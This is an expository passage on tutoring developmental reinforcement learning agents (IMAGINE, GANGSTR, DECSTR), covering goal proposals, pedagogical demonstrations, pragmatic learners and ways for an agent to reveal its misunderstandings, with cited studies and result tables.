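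### Why was so little tutoring enough?

IMAGINE's agents did worse when their partner was present in only 10% of episodes throughout training, whereas GANGSTR did well with a tutor present in 0.2%. The difference is that IMAGINE's partner supplies the labels for the reward function, while GANGSTR's tutor supplies only goals, and a fixed check determines whether the agent has reached them.

If a tutor proposed goals to an agent with a learned reward, the agent would find success hardest to judge for goals just beyond its abilities, because it has never reached them and its reward function has no examples of success for them. The function might still judge a new combination of known words correctly, as it did for growing plants. For a new kind of outcome, two suggestions per thousand episodes would not be enough, because the tutor would have to stay and say whether the agent had succeeded.

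A human tutor would also struggle to track every configuration the agent has discovered. A program could do this and offer the tutor a few candidate goals. Alternatively, the agent could ask for help when it stops improving, and Akakzia and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind as future work.

A language model might take over the planning. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model predict how the choice of training goals will affect a learner in Craftax, a survival game similar to Crafter. The prompt includes the kind of model of the learner that the checklist requires of a tutor. A single policy learns every goal, and the learner earns a reward only for reaching the selected goal, not for progress towards it. The prompt also includes an instruction not to assume that the learner can reason in language or knows how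 the game works. This is sensible, because a tutor that overestimates a learner will propose goals far beyond its frontier.

A language model may also propose different goals than a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such a difference when models choose goals for their own learning. If models also differ from people when choosing goals for others, an agent that learned well from a simulated tutor might respond quite differently to a human one.

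### Demonstrations that reveal their purpose

A teacher can also show the agent what to do, but the agent then has to infer the goal. Suppose the green and red blocks are together, the blue block is further away, and the goal is to have blue close to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the other two, it ends up close to red as well, so the agent can't tell which block mattered. The teacher can avoid this ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one instead.

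Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, built a simulated teacher and learner around this example. The learner infers the goal G of a demonstration d by considering how likely it would be to act that way itself:

P(G | d) ∝ P(G) × ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, G),

where π is the learner's own policy and the product runs over every action in the demonstration. With invented numbers, if the learner would move blue to the pair with a probability of 0.3 whether the goal was "blue close to green" or "blue close to red", the demonstration tells it nothing. If it would move green to blue with a probability of 0.2 for the first goal and 0.01 for the second, it can be 95% sure of the first.

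The researchers trained an ordinary teacher to reach 35 goals with three blocks. A pedagogical teacher also earned an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal correctly from its own movements. In 500 ambiguous situations, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary teacher. They gave some learners the same extra reward and called them pragmatic. The others were literal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the results were:

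| Teacher | Learner | Infers the teacher's goal | Reaches goals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Most of the gain came from changing the learner. This is encouraging for robots that learn from untrained people, because designers can change the robot but not the people who teach it. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap narrowed, and the product was 0.70 for the plainest pair and 0.82 for the best.

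Even the smaller number, 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, adds up to 3,500, which would be a burden for a person. With fewer than 100 per goal, no version mastered all the goals. The learner also depended on reliable feedback, because the teacher told it after every demonstration whether it had guessed the goal correctly. The teacher gives the same demonstration to every learner. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other, although such models are among the basics of tutoring on the checklist.

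Clear teaching can also limit a learner's own exploration. ELTE Babalabor's *Exploring the unknown*, a page by a child-development laboratory in Budapest, gives the example of a study in which an adult showed children a new object with four hidden features but demonstrated only one. A plausible explanation is that children assume a knowledgeable adult would have shown them anything else worth knowing. If so, they are drawing a conclusion from silence, much as IMAGINE's agent does. An agent that recognized when it was being taught might therefore learn the lesson faster but explore less. To keep it exploring, the teacher would need a way to tell it that there is more to find.

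### Whose goal comes first?

When HME's tutor proposes a goal, GANGSTR pursues it immediately. The designers fix in advance how often the tutor speaks, so the agent never has to choose between the tutor's goal and its own. Sigaud and colleagues think a more realistic agent should weigh the two. Agents that weighed them differently would be more or less teachable, as children are, and the researchers describe this variation as a form of personality.

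A single weight is unlikely to be enough, because people propose goals for different reasons. "Try putting the blue one on top" is a suggestion for practice, and an agent that is about to master something else could reasonably postpone it. "Bring me a towel" is a request from someone who needs one. "Don't throw cups" should override the agent's own interests completely. An IMAGINE-style agent can't represent a prohibition like this, because descriptions only add goals to its list.

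Two projects address parts of the problem. *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?*, by Nguyen and Oudeyer, presents a robot that explores by itself, picks its own goals, and decides when to ask for help and which of several teachers to ask. The method doesn't cover advice the robot didn't ask for. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) treats the wider question of how to align what a robot learns by itself with what its user wants. It proposes a formal framework built on the idea of purpose, with a three-level hierarchy of motivations.

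Users can discuss goals in words with agents built on language models. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) generates its own tasks, and the user can give it feedback from time to time, including on how it should generate goals. A person can therefore say "spend less time on towers" and change a whole class of future goals, which neither IMAGINE's partner nor HME's tutor can do. But the agent has no explicit rule for weighing the instruction against its own tasks, so the outcome depends on how the language model interprets the instruction.

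### How can an agent show what it has misunderstood?

A tutor can correct a misunderstanding only after noticing it. IMAGINE's agent announces its goal in the partner's own words, so an agent that has the wrong idea of "top left" still says "go top left". Its behaviour reveals more about what it understands, which is why the checklist credits it with showing its understanding by acting. But failure alone is hard to interpret. If a robot leaves a knife on the counter after someone asks it to put the knife in the drawer, it may have misunderstood "drawer", or it may be unable to open one.

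In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), the learner restates the goal in different words. The world has a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block, and each of the three goals is to bring a different pair together. An instruction can mention only one feature of each block, so "put blue next to red" could refer to either blue block.

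A naive teacher picks at random from the instructions that are true of a goal. Based on the researchers' list of 14 instructions, about 63% of its choices also fit another goal. A pedagogical teacher uses only instructions that fit a single goal, such as "put striped next to red".

After each instruction, the learner infers a goal and restates it with an instruction of its own. The teacher infers a goal from the restatement and, if it isn't the intended one, says so and starts again. Otherwise the learner goes ahead. A literal learner never changes how it uses words, while a pragmatic one subtracts 0.1 from the probability of using the misunderstood restatement for that goal, then rescales the rest.

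Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that pedagogical teaching and pragmatic learning each helped, and that the two together helped most. Literal learners made errors at the same rate throughout training, while pragmatic learners with a pedagogical teacher eventually stopped making them. Unlike literal learners, pragmatic learners could also adapt to a teacher's habits, such as always referring to blocks by colour. With human tutors, this ability could be more useful than pedagogical teaching, since people have such habits and may not notice them.

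Having the learner restate the goal doesn't catch every mistake. Suppose the teacher wants the red block next to the striped one and says "put blue next to red". A literal learner slightly favours the wrong interpretation, that the teacher means the plain blue block, by 8 to 7. It then restates this goal with one of seven instructions that are true of it, but four of them, such as "put red next to blue", also fit what the teacher meant. If the learner uses one of those four, the teacher may approve the misunderstanding. An agent seeking confirmation therefore needs to choose its words as carefully as a pedagogical teacher.

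DECSTR's network turns a sentence into a specific configuration before the arm moves, so a program could draw the proposed arrangement on a screen instead of describing it in words, and let the person reject it.

IMAGINE has no such target to display, but it could show the person moments from its memory. For "go top left", it could pick a few that the reward function accepts and a few it narrowly rejects, and ask whether each one counts. If the reward function had wrongly learned that the corner counts only when the gripper is empty, a rejected picture of the agent holding a cat in that corner would expose the mistake.

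The same method would work for imagined goals, which never receive labels in IMAGINE. Asking about five moments for each of the 136 imagined goals would take 680 questions, or about two hours at ten seconds each. The teacher only needs to answer yes or no, because the agent already has the sentence.
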